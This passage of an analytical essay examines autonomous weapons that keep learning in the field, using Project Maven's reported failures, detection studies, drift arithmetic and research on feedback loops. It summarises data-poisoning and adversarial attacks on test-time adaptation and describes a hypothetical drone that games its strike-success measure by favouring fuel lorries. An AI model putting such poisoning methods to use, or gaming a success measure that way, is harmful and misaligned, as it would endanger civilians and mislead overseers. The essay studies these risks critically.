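Defense One also explained why armies are prone to this problem. A company that builds driverless cars can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians from every angle. An army may have plenty of overhead imagery but little other imagery, and it cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles whenever it likes.

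### Project Maven in snow and jungle

Project Maven has been used under changed conditions in an actual war, although only as software that suggests targets to people. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), published in April, repeats Bloomberg's figures that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. The figures probably date from February 2024 at the latest, because OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarised what appears to be the Bloomberg article on 29 February.

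In snow, the software missed about seventy tanks in a hundred, up from forty. York gives no figure for soldiers looking at the same snowy pictures, but they would presumably also have scored below 84%. The percentages don't show how often Maven mistook something else for a tank.

Manson's book has since added detail. She told The Wire China in 2026 that models that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. According to the book review *Point, click, destroy* (2026), their success rate in Afghanistan had been 70%. In Ukraine in 2022, scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models had trouble with snow and could not tell a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so a weapon might waste munitions on wrecks. Manson had already written about Maven for Bloomberg, so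 the 2024 and 2026 figures may come from overlapping reporting and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

The review also describes false detections. Early models labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Those models were immature, but long after Maven arrived in Ukraine it was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, the imaginary loitering drone's ten-kilometre square would contain a thousand false detections. The rate would not apply directly to the drone, because Maven looks for many kinds of object and the drone for only one. Still, an analyst can discard a false detection, while an autonomous weapon with two munitions could use both on false targets.

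Maven's models missed real targets and flagged false ones. These errors support the humanitarian argument for updating a model that no longer fits its surroundings, but grounding the weapon until someone has checked the model would address the same danger.

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis, is more positive. Its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving the models to "meet or exceed human" performance among Maven's achievements. The page gives no numbers and does not name the terrain or weather, so the claim could be true in a clear desert but not in a Ukrainian winter. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), the agency's director said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80%. That figure does not measure accuracy, and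 a faster system can also deliver false detections sooner.

### AI-guided drones in combat

There are fewer public measurements of weapons that recognise targets on board. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate, not a trial result, but he had little reason to understate his own products' performance. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet still left the final decision to strike to a human operator.

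American efforts have had similar trouble. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the drones she investigated. Developers adapted Maven's models to run on board and trained them on a huge amount of data on Chinese ships, and the models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. She attributed part of the failure to late deliveries, rivalry between offices and the difficulty of fitting software to many different aircraft, so changed conditions do not explain all of it. On small boats with a single camera, she told The Wire China, a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking. A second camera might help such boats more than further learning would.

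Fixed software seems to do better against stationary targets. In 2024 an unnamed source told CNN, according to York, that Ukrainian long-range drones carried a computer with satellite and terrain data, which kept them accurate under jamming. People had planned the flights in advance. A target such as a refinery cannot be moved or hidden under branches, and the drone does not have to classify it as military or civilian. Matviyuk likewise considered autonomous targeting effective in large offensives against targets without camouflage.

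### Tests on new ground and in bad weather

Civilian researchers publish their methods, so their results are easier to judge. Most report mean average precision, or mAP, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each type of object, they vary the confidence score needed for a detection, measure the share of detections that are right and the share of objects found at each score, and combine the results into one figure. They then average the figures for all the types, so an mAP of 50 does not mean that half the detections are correct. Usually, a detection counts as right only if it has the right label and its box overlaps the true box by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

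*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software trained to find replica landmines on the ground in one country works in another. The study trained 35 detectors from nine families on pictures from Italy, then tested them on held-out Italian pictures and on pictures from the United States. The American pictures also differed in slope, camera angle, distance and the look of the mines. All 35 detectors were less accurate on the American pictures. Five versions of YOLOv8, a popular fast detector, fell from an average mAP (mean average precision) of 87.5 to 42.9.

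But RF-DETR-Large, a slower detector, fell only from 88.0 to 79.9. The two detectors scored almost equally well on familiar ground, but the other lost five times as much on unfamiliar ground. Larger models did not consistently hold up better than smaller ones, so Lekhak and colleagues attribute the difference to the detector's design and what it had learned to represent. An army could therefore avoid much of the loss by choosing a better fixed model, but only if it tests on unfamiliar ground before it buys. RF-DETR-Large still missed about a third of the American mines at its working setting.

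The study also gives reason to treat reported collapses with caution, since most of one apparent software failure came from a mistake in the test. An earlier release of the dataset had swapped the labels for the two types of mine in the American pictures. Versions of YOLOv8 trained on that release scored an average of 10.1 on those pictures, and the same detections scored 35.0 once the researchers corrected the labels. The public has no way to check whether errors of this kind affect the figures for Maven or the Air Force program.

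In images taken from aircraft, fog causes false detections as well as misses. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) examined drone images taken in real haze, dense fog and snow. Height and dense fog together blurred the objects, which made the software more likely to confuse background structures with targets. These conditions are closer to a loitering munition's than those of a landmine survey are, although the software was only detecting objects and its mistakes had no consequences.

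### Retraining and automatic adaptation compared

Maven is the clearest military example of retraining that worked. When its scores collapsed in 2022, the Americans collected satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had contractors retrain the models. Manson described overnight retraining to Bateman, but told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both could be true if each round took a night and the models needed many rounds. According to the review, a single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the number of models eventually fell from more than 1,500 to two dozen for use in Ukraine.

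Armies are trying to move retraining closer to the front. An official told Defense One in 2025 that troops in a test programme called GAMBLER were building their own models on the ground from drone and hand-held sensor data. This could speed up retraining while keeping people in charge of it, but it could also leave less time and fewer specialists to test each version.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly retraining a model for one setting can make it worse in others, even ones that its original training covered. They imagine a weapon that was trained on data from many climates but field-tested only in temperate Europe, and that then underperforms in the tropics. A model tuned to one Ukrainian winter might need checking again before the summer.

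In *FogTTA*, Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a fixed model, a model that adapts by itself and one that learned from labelled pictures of the new conditions. They began with RF-DETR, trained on clear pictures of city streets, and tested it on the same kind of streets with artificial fog. In the adaptive version, the deployed model labels each incoming picture, and a copy of it trains to produce the same labels from a distorted version of the picture. The deployed model's weights then move one thousandth of the way towards the copy's. The loss formula makes doubtful labels count for less, and each picture is used only once.

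In fog, the fixed model reached an mAP of 56.1, the adaptive one 57.6 and the one trained on labelled fog 60.8. Adaptation required no labelling and improved detection of all eight types of object, from pedestrians to trains, but its gain was about a third of the gain from training on labelled fog. Three older adaptive methods in the same comparison scored between 28.7 and 33.7, well below RF-DETR without adaptation, so a better detector seems to have raised scores much more than adaptation did.

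In the earlier example, the enemy alters its tanks every sixty days and retraining takes ten. These scores can be applied to it on the generous assumption that a new appearance is about as hard to handle as this fog. An army that retrains would score 56.1 for ten days and 60.8 for fifty, an average of 60.0, while a drone that only adapted itself would stay at 57.6. Retraining would have to take about 41 of the sixty days before the adaptive drone did better on average. Using adaptation during the ten-day wait would raise the army's average from 60.0 to about 60.3. If the enemy changed its tanks too quickly for retraining, the 1.5 points from adaptation would be the only gain available.

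A combat drone could gain more or less than that, because the fog was artificial and did not vary as weather does, and nobody in the streets was trying to hide. The combined score also does not show whether adaptation reduced false detections or only helped the system find more real objects, and these improvements have very different value for a weapon.

Other tests suggest that the best way to adapt depends on how bad the conditions are. In *CD-Buffer*, Song, Kim and Hwang (2026) compared methods that add small correcting modules to a detector with methods that switch off the internal signals the weather has corrupted most. Adding modules worked better in moderate fog, and switching signals off worked better in severe fog, where there was less left to correct. They built a system that balances the two according to how far each signal has moved from its values in clear weather. An army that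 chose a single method because it worked in light haze might find that it helped least in thick fog, where its drones were weakest.

Some of these methods adjust the signals inside the model instead of training it on its own guesses. They measure the average and spread of those signals and shift them back towards the values from training, much as a photographer corrects the contrast of a hazy picture. This avoids teaching the model a wrong label and suits changed inputs, but it is riskier when the proportions of different objects have changed. A road full of civilian lorries produces different averages from a training set that was half tanks, even in clear weather, and software that shifts those averages back could make some lorries look more like tanks. Where the meaning of a picture has changed, neither adjusting the signals nor training on guesses can help much, because a drone that has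 always classified covered pickups as civilian will keep labelling them that way.

The best evidence for automatic adaptation thus comes from cases where the weather or the sensor has changed but the correct labels are still the same. But the fog test covered only a single pass through one set of pictures, so its gains do not rule out a collapse in software that keeps adapting for months.

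## How learning from its own actions shifts a weapon's behaviour

A weapon that kept learning for months would train on guesses made by earlier versions of itself, and its own flights and strikes would determine which pictures and results it learned from next. In a fleet, other drones would learn its mistakes too. Any of these loops can make a small early error grow into a large one, even if nobody changes the weapon's orders.

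### Training on its own guesses

An example with invented numbers shows how self-labelling can go wrong. Suppose nine in ten vehicles are civilian, and the loitering drone gives each vehicle a score. Civilian vehicles' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Military vehicles' scores are also normally distributed, with a mean of +1 and the same standard deviation. The drone flags every vehicle that scores above a threshold, which starts at 0, halfway between the two means.

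At each update, the software labels every vehicle above the threshold as military and every vehicle below it as civilian. It then averages the scores in each group and puts the threshold midway:

new threshold = (average score above the old threshold + average score below it) ÷ 2

At first, about 63% of the flagged vehicles are civilian ones with unusually high scores, so the group labelled military averages 0.81 instead of 1. The group labelled civilian has lost its highest scorers and averages −1.27 instead of −1. The midpoint between the two averages, which becomes the new threshold, is −0.23. This lower threshold flags more civilian vehicles, and the next update starts from it.

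| Updates | Threshold | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Military vehicles caught | Agreement with the labels just learned from | Vehicles sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 84% | – | 84% |
| 1 | −0.23 | 22% | 89% | 94% | 79% |
| 2 | −0.38 | 27% | 92% | 96% | 75% |
| 3 | −0.48 | 30% | 93% | 97% | 72% |
| 4 | −0.54 | 32% | 94% | 98% | 70% |

The drone's labels record only what the software guessed, so agreement with them doesn't show which vehicles were military. A threshold always agrees 100% with the labels it produced. Agreement between the new threshold and the old labels rises from 94% to 98% even as the weapon gets worse.

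If half the traffic were military, the errors on the two sides would cancel and the threshold would stay at 0. It drifts because most of the traffic is civilian, as it is on most roads. The updates also move the threshold in the wrong direction. With this traffic, a threshold of about +1.1 would give the fewest mistakes overall, although it would miss more than half of the military vehicles.

Drift can also make a weapon fail to recognise its targets. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) simulated a similar model in which the two groups were equally common. At each step, 10% of the correct positive labels were flipped to negative, to imitate a difficult run of data. The software gradually labelled more of the positive group negative, until it labelled everything negative. Without the flipped labels, it stayed accurate. A weapon that drifted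 this way would stop attacking, which is bad for its owner but much safer for civilians than the drift in the table.

In the analysis, the speed of collapse depends on the error rate, the mix of the groups, the size of each update and how far apart the groups are. Tests on photographs showed a similar pattern. One collapsed model labelled almost every animal a deer and used "airplane" for vehicles. A military recogniser might likewise confuse army lorries with civilian ones long before it confused either with a house.

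### When adaptation keeps running

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested image recognisers on long streams of everyday photographs with artificial distortions that gradually faded into one another, at three levels of difficulty. With one type of recogniser, the fixed model was right 55% of the time on the easiest stream, 42% on the medium one and 15% on the hardest. An adaptive method called CMF raised the first two figures to 62% and 52%, but scored under 2% on the hardest stream. REM, a 2025 method, did even better on the two easier streams but scored 11% on the hardest, also below the fixed model. Adaptation helped most where the fixed model already worked fairly well, and sometimes sharply reduced accuracy where the fixed model was weakest.

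How long a model keeps learning matters, as well as how difficult the conditions are. Hoang and colleagues tested image classifiers on small photographs in ten categories, repeating the same severe distortions twenty times. A fixed model, which did not learn during the test, was wrong 43.5% of the time on every pass. A model updated by a method called RoTTA was wrong 24.6% of the time on the first pass, but by the seventh it was making more errors than the fixed model, and by the twentieth its error rate was 70.3%.

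Another method, TRIBE, failed with less warning. On a larger set of photographs, its error rate rose slowly from 63.6% to 79.8% over ten passes, still better than the fixed model's 82%. Two passes later it was 96.5%. Anyone who stopped testing after ten passes would have concluded that TRIBE was losing some of its advantage but was still worth using.

Several other methods did badly from the first pass on the smaller set. The pictures were ordered so that similar categories arrived together, and methods built for a more even mixture had error rates above 70%. A drone following a convoy would receive a similar stream of images.

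These experiments used everyday photographs, severe artificial distortions and many more categories than a weapon may need. They show that self-labelling can collapse, but not how often it would do so in a particular drone. Having fewer categories may not help. Several methods lost accuracy as they repeatedly processed a set of images with 109 categories, and Lim and colleagues suggest that having so few categories may have made the methods collapse earlier. They did not test software that only separates military vehicles from everything else.

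Self-adapting software can also lose older skills, as repeatedly retrained models can. Lim and colleagues measured this by running software repeatedly through pictures with four kinds of distortion and comparing its accuracy on each kind with its earlier best. On the tenth visit, one version averaged 1.9 points below its best. Another averaged 0.6 points above, because it kept the parameters that had mattered most for earlier pictures close to their accumulated values.

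That loss is small compared with a collapse. But the software encountered each old condition again in every cycle, whereas a drone that spent a whole winter over snow would not encounter its earlier conditions during that time.

### Learning only from places it visits

Correct labels would not prevent another feedback loop, because a weapon's choices also determine which data it collects. Police forces have the same problem when software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines where the only officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, making a return visit more likely.

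If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, sending them in proportion to crime would divide the visits almost equally. But in the model, the share going to the second neighbourhood tends towards 100%. If the crime rates are exactly equal, the final division depends on chance and on the model's starting values, and the software never learns that the neighbourhoods are alike.

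The researchers also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. Based on their estimates of drug use, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation moved towards sending every patrol there. Including crime reports from residents, which do not depend on where officers go, reduced the error but did not remove it.

Drones searching two roads for armoured vehicles could likewise end up flying almost only along the northern one, because they had found slightly more vehicles there. The comparison with policing is imperfect, because vehicles may leave a road after an attack, which could break the feedback loop or lead the drones to follow them. Ensign and colleagues also assumed that officers recorded crime accurately. A drone that was poor at recognising vehicles would bring back records that were wrong as well as drawn mostly from one road.

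This problem also affects target recognition, though less obviously. If the drone gives a caged tank a low score, it flies past without getting a closer picture, and nobody learns that it missed a target. If it gives a tractor a high score, it approaches, and a strike may leave a wreck that somebody can inspect. Records of its attacks would therefore contain some of its false alarms but almost none of its misses. Software that learned only from those records might become less likely to attack, and the records would not show how many tanks it had missed.

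Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by discarding records from each area in proportion to how often patrols visit it. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software drops 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those from the other area. With this change, their urns moved towards the true crime rates.

This would waste many flights. If 990 flights out of 1,000 followed the northern road, the software would keep the records of only about ten of them, plus about ten from the southern road. To get more usable data, commanders would have to send drones regularly to places where they expected to find nothing. Unarmed drones could make these flights, but an armed drone should certainly not attack an unlikely target to find out what it was.

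### Scoring its own strikes

A weapon trained by reinforcement learning needs a score for the result of each action. The number of enemy vehicles destroyed would be a natural measure, but a person or a machine would have to judge whether each vehicle was destroyed and whether it belonged to the enemy.

Suppose a drone records a strike as successful if its camera detects fire afterwards, which happens in 40% of strikes on tanks and 90% of strikes on fuel lorries. Suppose it also wrongly flags some fuel lorries as armoured vehicles. Software that learned to choose the flagged vehicles most likely to produce a recorded success would favour the lorries. Its recorded success rate could rise from 40% towards 90% as it destroyed fewer tanks.

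The measure could also confirm a mistaken identification. If the recogniser classified a bus as an armoured vehicle and the strike burned it, the damage assessment might record "armoured vehicle destroyed". Software that used successful strikes as training examples would then learn to classify similar buses as armoured vehicles. The explosion would have added no information about what the target was, but the record would look more reliable than an ordinary guess.

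Colijn and Podar give the hypothetical example of a weapon meant to suppress the enemy by reducing the sound of gunfire. It begins to attack building sites and fireworks, because silencing them also reduces the noise. They did not test this scenario. Commanders would probably notice such attacks fairly soon, but a gradual shift towards attacking vehicles that burn well could look like improving performance.

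Experiments provide evidence of a simpler version of the problem. Some adaptive recognisers train themselves to give more confident answers, because confident answers to familiar pictures are usually right. Lim and colleagues tested one such method, ETA, on the same type of recogniser as CMF. Accuracy fell from 55% to 45% on the easiest stream and from 15% to about 1% on the hardest. As models approach collapse, they give increasingly strong scores to a few categories, which meets the training objective even though confidence is no longer a useful sign of accuracy.

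### Passing a mistake to the fleet

If 99 drones keep the threshold at 0 and one has drifted to −0.54, the plain average across the fleet is about −0.005, and the error practically disappears.

But a server might reasonably give more weight to drones that have seen more vehicles. Suppose the drifted drone has seen 5,000 vehicles on a road full of refugees, while each of the others has seen fifty. It then supplies about half of the fleet's data and moves the shared threshold to about −0.27. The share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged rises from 16% to 23% on all 100 drones, including the 99 that had not drifted.

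Averaging across drones also doesn't help if they all watch mostly civilian traffic, because they will all drift the same way. Once they share a model, their agreement adds little evidence, because a hundred drones that all mislabel a tractor as military are repeating one mistake. The experiments by Hoang and Lim and their colleagues each followed a single model at a time, so this part of the argument relies on arithmetic rather than their results.

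### Why settling down is not the same as being right

The drift caused by repeated learning can level off. If the drone in the illustration kept learning, its threshold would settle at about −0.66, where the drone would wrongly flag 37% of civilian vehicles.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models that change the data from which their successors learn. A bank, for example, may predict that a customer will default and charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears when a model with parameters θ is in use. In the next round, the engineers choose the parameters that fit those data best:

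θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

The loss is the number that training is meant to minimise. Repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if ε < γ ÷ β. Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ ÷ γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

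If the data change too much in response to the model, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. Each new model learns to predict the latest outcome, which reverses the next one, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. A weapon could get into a similar cycle if the enemy always avoided whichever road the weapon had learned to search.

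At a stable point, the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, but a different model might have lower error on the data that its use would produce. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias grows with the strength of the forecast. If the natural bias is 0.2 and the feedback strength is also 0.2, retraining settles on a forecast strength of 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The lowest error comes at 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.33, though the difference in error is slight in this case.

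*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges on the worst possible model. With suitable numbers, each round multiplies the parameter θ by 0.75, while the true average loss is −0.25θ². Starting from θ = 1, the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and eventually to 0, its highest value. Each version does worse in use than the one before, even though it is the best fit to the data that version left.

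Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, all stable points lie close to the best model when feedback is weak. This supports keeping feedback weak by retraining on a broad collection of labelled pictures that depends little on where the weapon flew.

The guarantee does not carry over directly to a drone's recogniser. It requires a bowl-shaped loss, which image-recognition networks generally lack, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any one of the assumptions fails. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but an enemy may change its methods for reasons unrelated to the model. Finally, a drone that labels its own data may never find out whether those labels were correct, unlike a bank, which eventually learns which borrowers defaulted.

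In practice, according to the same survey, engineers stop retraining once the updates become small enough. In the threshold illustration, an engineer who stopped the first time the threshold moved by less than 0.05 would leave it at −0.58, where the drone wrongly flags 34% of civilian vehicles.

### Confirming the labels

The most direct remedy is to give the software confirmed labels for the vehicles. In the illustration, the true group averages are −1 and +1, so confirmed labels for every vehicle would return the threshold to 0 in one update, however far it had drifted.

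Checking a random sample of vehicles would work fairly well. If people checked 100 vehicles, about ten would be military, and the resulting threshold would typically be within 0.17 of the correct value. With 1,000 vehicles, the typical error would be about 0.05. The sample would have to include vehicles that the drone had ignored, because checking only its targets would again leave out the military vehicles it had missed.

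In combat, somebody has to find out what each vehicle was. Analysts can label a clear recording in seconds, but a blurred picture of a covered pickup may require another aircraft, an informant or a patrol on the ground. Using them takes time and can get people killed, and jamming may keep the answers from reaching the drone. The vehicles that are hardest to confirm are also likely to be the most important for training the software. If an army left them out, its labels would be accurate but would cover an unrepresentative set of easy cases.

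Having people confirm the labels also reduces the speed advantage of learning in the field. If they must check the pictures anyway, testing and approving the new version may add only a few hours or days.

### Going back to the tested version

An army could let the software learn but restore the approved parameters at regular intervals. This is simple and often works. In the twenty-pass test by Hoang and colleagues, software reset this way kept its error rate at about 32%, compared with 43.5% for the fixed model, and showed no sign of collapse.

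Resetting the threshold limits drift but does not remove it. If the drone in the illustration made five flights, one at each threshold in the table, and then reset to 0, it would wrongly flag about 25% of civilian vehicles on average, compared with 16% for a fixed threshold.

A reset also throws away useful learning. On the hardest stream, Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of regular resets made the software worse, by an average of 11.6 points. It then needed nearly 14,000 pictures (214 batches of 64) to recover. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports similar sharp drops and argues that no single interval between resets is likely to suit every case.

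Lim and colleagues' alternative resets the software only when its answers become unusually concentrated on a few categories, and restores the layers nearest the output first. Harmful resets then lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches. On the hardest stream, the method raised the accuracy of the best earlier combination from 15.4% to 22.2%. They describe this as a 44% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but the software was still wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

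Resetting the loitering drone would restore the model that could not recognise caged tanks. A reset in flight could also suddenly change the drone's behaviour in the middle of an attack. If resets are triggered when the model keeps giving the same few answers, a real column of tanks might trigger one too, because without true labels the software can't distinguish a collapsed model from a road where most vehicles are alike. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets could even improve average accuracy, but a commander may care more about accuracy over the next ten minutes.

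Resetting between flights avoids the sudden change and means each flight begins with software that the test results apply to. The army would also have to reset the fleet server, or the drone would download the drifted model again before take-off.

### Limiting how far the software may move

Developers can also penalise changes that move the parameters away from their tested values. Hoang and colleagues found that a fixed penalty of this kind made almost no difference. The average error over twenty passes was 42.6% without the penalty, 43.3% with a weak one and 42.0% with a stronger one. How far the parameters have moved is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, because a small change in some parameters can alter more answers than a large change in others.

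Tying the software's answers to those of the original model worked much better, reducing the average error to 25.4%. The full method, which also tightened its limits as the model moved away from its starting point, reduced the error to 22.8%. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that even the full method cannot guarantee that errors stop accumulating.

Holding the software close to its original model makes improvement slower or smaller. When Lim and colleagues tested the full method on their easiest stream with a different recogniser, it raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, while a less restricted method reached 50%. The restriction also keeps the software close to the original model's mistakes, such as its wrong answer for caged tanks.

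The threshold illustration shows the same trade-off. Suppose the army forbids the threshold to move more than 0.2 from its tested position. With the original traffic, the drone then wrongly flags at most about 21% of civilian vehicles. But if fog lowers every score by 1, the threshold should move to −1, where the drone would again catch 84% of military vehicles. The limit stops the threshold at −0.2, where the drone catches 58%, not much better than the 50% it would catch without learning. Limiting each update to 0.05 instead would allow the full correction in twenty updates, but would also allow the original drift to reach −0.54 in eleven.

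## How an enemy can deceive the weapon or corrupt what it learns

Unlike the weather, an enemy can deliberately seek out conditions in which a recognition model fails. Suppose the loitering drone's model recognises a tank under 99 of 100 kinds of cover. If crews chose covers at random, the drone would miss about one tank in a hundred. But an enemy that tries different covers and watches which tanks survive can find the one that works and use it on every tank. The drone would then miss nearly all of them, even though its software hadn't changed and its test results were accurate.

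Simmons-Edler and colleagues call AI brittle because its performance can fall quickly outside its training conditions, sometimes because of variations that a person would expect to be irrelevant. An enemy in war has a strong reason to search for such variations, which testers in peacetime find by luck.

An enemy can use a weakness like this to deceive the weapon at the moment of use, for example with a dummy tank that draws a missile. This works on both fixed and learning weapons. Data poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from, so that it behaves wrongly later, perhaps in a different place. It can't affect a model that never changes. Periodic retraining is vulnerable because the recordings come from the battlefield, but people look at those recordings before the drones are updated.

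### Decoys and changed outlines

Armies have long used dummy tanks, and the war in Ukraine gives some idea of how target-recognition software handles such tricks. Camouflage hid many targets from Ihor Matviyuk's drones. Crews weld cages onto tanks mainly to keep drones from reaching the armour, but the cages also change the outline that the software learned to recognise. Project Maven's models confused wrecks with working tanks, so a wreck could serve as a ready-made decoy.

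These cases show that hiding works and that cheap decoys probably would too, but not how often a decoy draws fire from a weapon that picks its own targets.

An enemy that captures one intact drone with a fixed model can test covers and dummies on it, and whatever fools that drone will fool every other drone with the same version. A learning weapon is harder to study this way, because the captured copy starts to go out of date as the others keep learning.

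### Learning as a remedy and as a way in

Suppose the enemy puts out inflatable tanks, and the drone wastes its munitions on them. A fixed model will attack the same dummies tomorrow. A learning weapon might stop if a heat sensor or a patrol's report shows that they were dummies. But if the drone labels its own pictures, learning makes the problem worse, because a dummy it classifies as a tank with a score of 0.97 enters its training data as another confirmed example of a tank.

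An enemy can exploit even what the weapon learns correctly. Once the drones have learned to ignore objects that look like inflatable tanks, the enemy can disguise real tanks as inflatable ones. This would not work against a fixed model, which would not have learned to ignore them. Correct lessons can also harm civilians. If fighters hide in covered pickups and the weapon learns to recognise those pickups, it endangers every farmer who owns one.

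Researchers disagree about which effect is larger. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning because they do not depend on one fixed set of training data. It also proposes studying how an attacker could poison a model gradually over many learning cycles without anyone noticing. Resistance to one batch of poisoned data is therefore weak evidence that a weapon could withstand the repeated attempts an enemy would make in a war.

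### Attacks on software that adapts during use

Many adaptive recognisers process pictures in batches and adjust themselves to each batch before identifying what the pictures show. A few malicious pictures can shift the averages that the software uses for the whole batch, and so change how it identifies a picture that nobody has altered.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on photographs with artificial distortions. The attacker chose one picture in a batch of 200 and a wrong label for it, then added malicious pictures to the batch. On a large set of everyday photographs, ten malicious pictures made the software give the chosen label in at least 92% of attempts, whichever of six adaptive methods it used. On a smaller set with ten categories, ten malicious pictures succeeded about a quarter of the time, and the attacker needed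 forty to succeed more than 80% of the time. A weapon that sorts vehicles into two categories might be harder still to attack this way, though nobody tested one.

The attacker in these experiments knew the model's current parameters and could see the other pictures in the batch. To get that information, an enemy would need something like inside access to the drone's computer. The main attack worked through the batch averages and did not need to make a lasting change to the parameters, so it falls somewhere between deception at the moment of use and poisoning. Software that adapts to one picture at a time avoids the problem, but Wu and colleagues say it usually performs worse.

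Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knew only the original model, saw only the model's answers to pictures the attacker submitted, and had to start after adaptation had begun. In a test with ten categories and severely distorted pictures, a fixed model was wrong 44% of the time. TENT, the simplest adaptive method, was wrong 20% of the time without an attack and 74% under the most effective one. But the error rate of CoTTA, which averages its changes over time, rose only from 16% to 18%. They concluded that adaptive methods are "more robust than previously believed".

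By a rough calculation from these figures, TENT would make fewer errors on average than the fixed model if the enemy attacked it less than about 44% of the time, and CoTTA would make fewer even under constant attack. On a harder set of photographs, every adaptive method made fewer errors than the fixed model under every attack that Su and colleagues tried, but the adaptive methods were still wrong up to 78% of the time, compared with 82% for the fixed model.

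But an average is a poor guide for a commander, because the enemy chooses when to attack and would presumably save the poisoned data for the week of an offensive. The comparison also leaves out deception at the moment of use, since nobody in these tests tried to fool the fixed model.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) later tested a more selective attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*. It was meant to make the software give a chosen wrong label only to pictures that carry a certain mark, and behave normally otherwise. The attacker knew the original model but not the adaptive method, the current parameters or anyone else's pictures. Across three sets of photographs and five adaptive methods, the attack succeeded between 67% and 97% of the time. Without it, the software gave the chosen label to fewer than 4% of the pictures. Before Nguyen and Nguyen adapted them,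 two older attacks designed for cruder aims succeeded less than 10% of the time on the ten-category set.

On a battlefield, the mark might be a painted pattern that makes the drone classify any vehicle as civilian. The drone would still recognise unmarked tanks, so its crew would have little reason to suspect anything. An alarm that detects when answers cluster in a few categories, like the one that triggers resets in Lim and colleagues' method, probably wouldn't go off either, because the overall mix of labels in these tests hardly changed.

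### When the attacker cannot see the model

A real enemy would know less than these attackers did. Capturing a drone may reveal its original parameters, or whatever parameters it had when it fell. Su and colleagues also let the attacker train a copy of the model to imitate its answers, but a real enemy wouldn't receive a drone's scores. It would see only which vehicles the drone attacks and which it passes over, and may not know why.

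Su and colleagues measured how much the answers help an attacker by attacking three adaptive methods with and without them. With ten categories, the average error was 19% without an attack. The best attack that used only the original model raised it to 35%, and the best one that used the imitation copy raised it to 43%, close to the 45% reached with full access to the current model. Most of the increase without the answers came from TENT, which was wrong 63% of the time, while the other two methods stayed below 24%. With a hundred categories, the error of one of those two, SAR, rose from 32% to 47% without the answers, slightly worse than the fixed model's.

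Keeping the current model secret helps a good deal only if the learning method is already careful. An army shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, because enemies often capture drones.

The attackers in these studies changed the pixels of digital pictures, often by amounts too small for a person to notice. An enemy on the ground has to work with paint, cloth, metal and heat, and the result must still work as distance, angle and light change. Wu and colleagues came a little closer to such conditions by disguising their malicious pictures as ordinary snowy ones, although the snow was digital. They still succeeded in about two-thirds of attempts with twenty malicious pictures out of 200. Nguyen and Nguyen say that the mark on a target could be a physical patch, but their attack also needs other altered pictures in the same batch. The laboratory results so far are good evidence that learning opens this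 route, but they show little about how easily an army could use it.

### Why a slow change may pass unnoticed

An enemy could corrupt what the drone in the threshold illustration learns without touching its software. Suppose half the real vehicles are military, so that without interference the threshold stays at 0 and the drone catches 84% of the military ones. The enemy then puts out ten dummies for every hundred real vehicles, with tank-like features exaggerated so that each dummy scores 4. The dummies raise the average score of the group labelled military, which moves the threshold to 0.24 at the next update. If the dummies stay, the threshold settles at about 0.64, and the drone catches only 64% of military vehicles.

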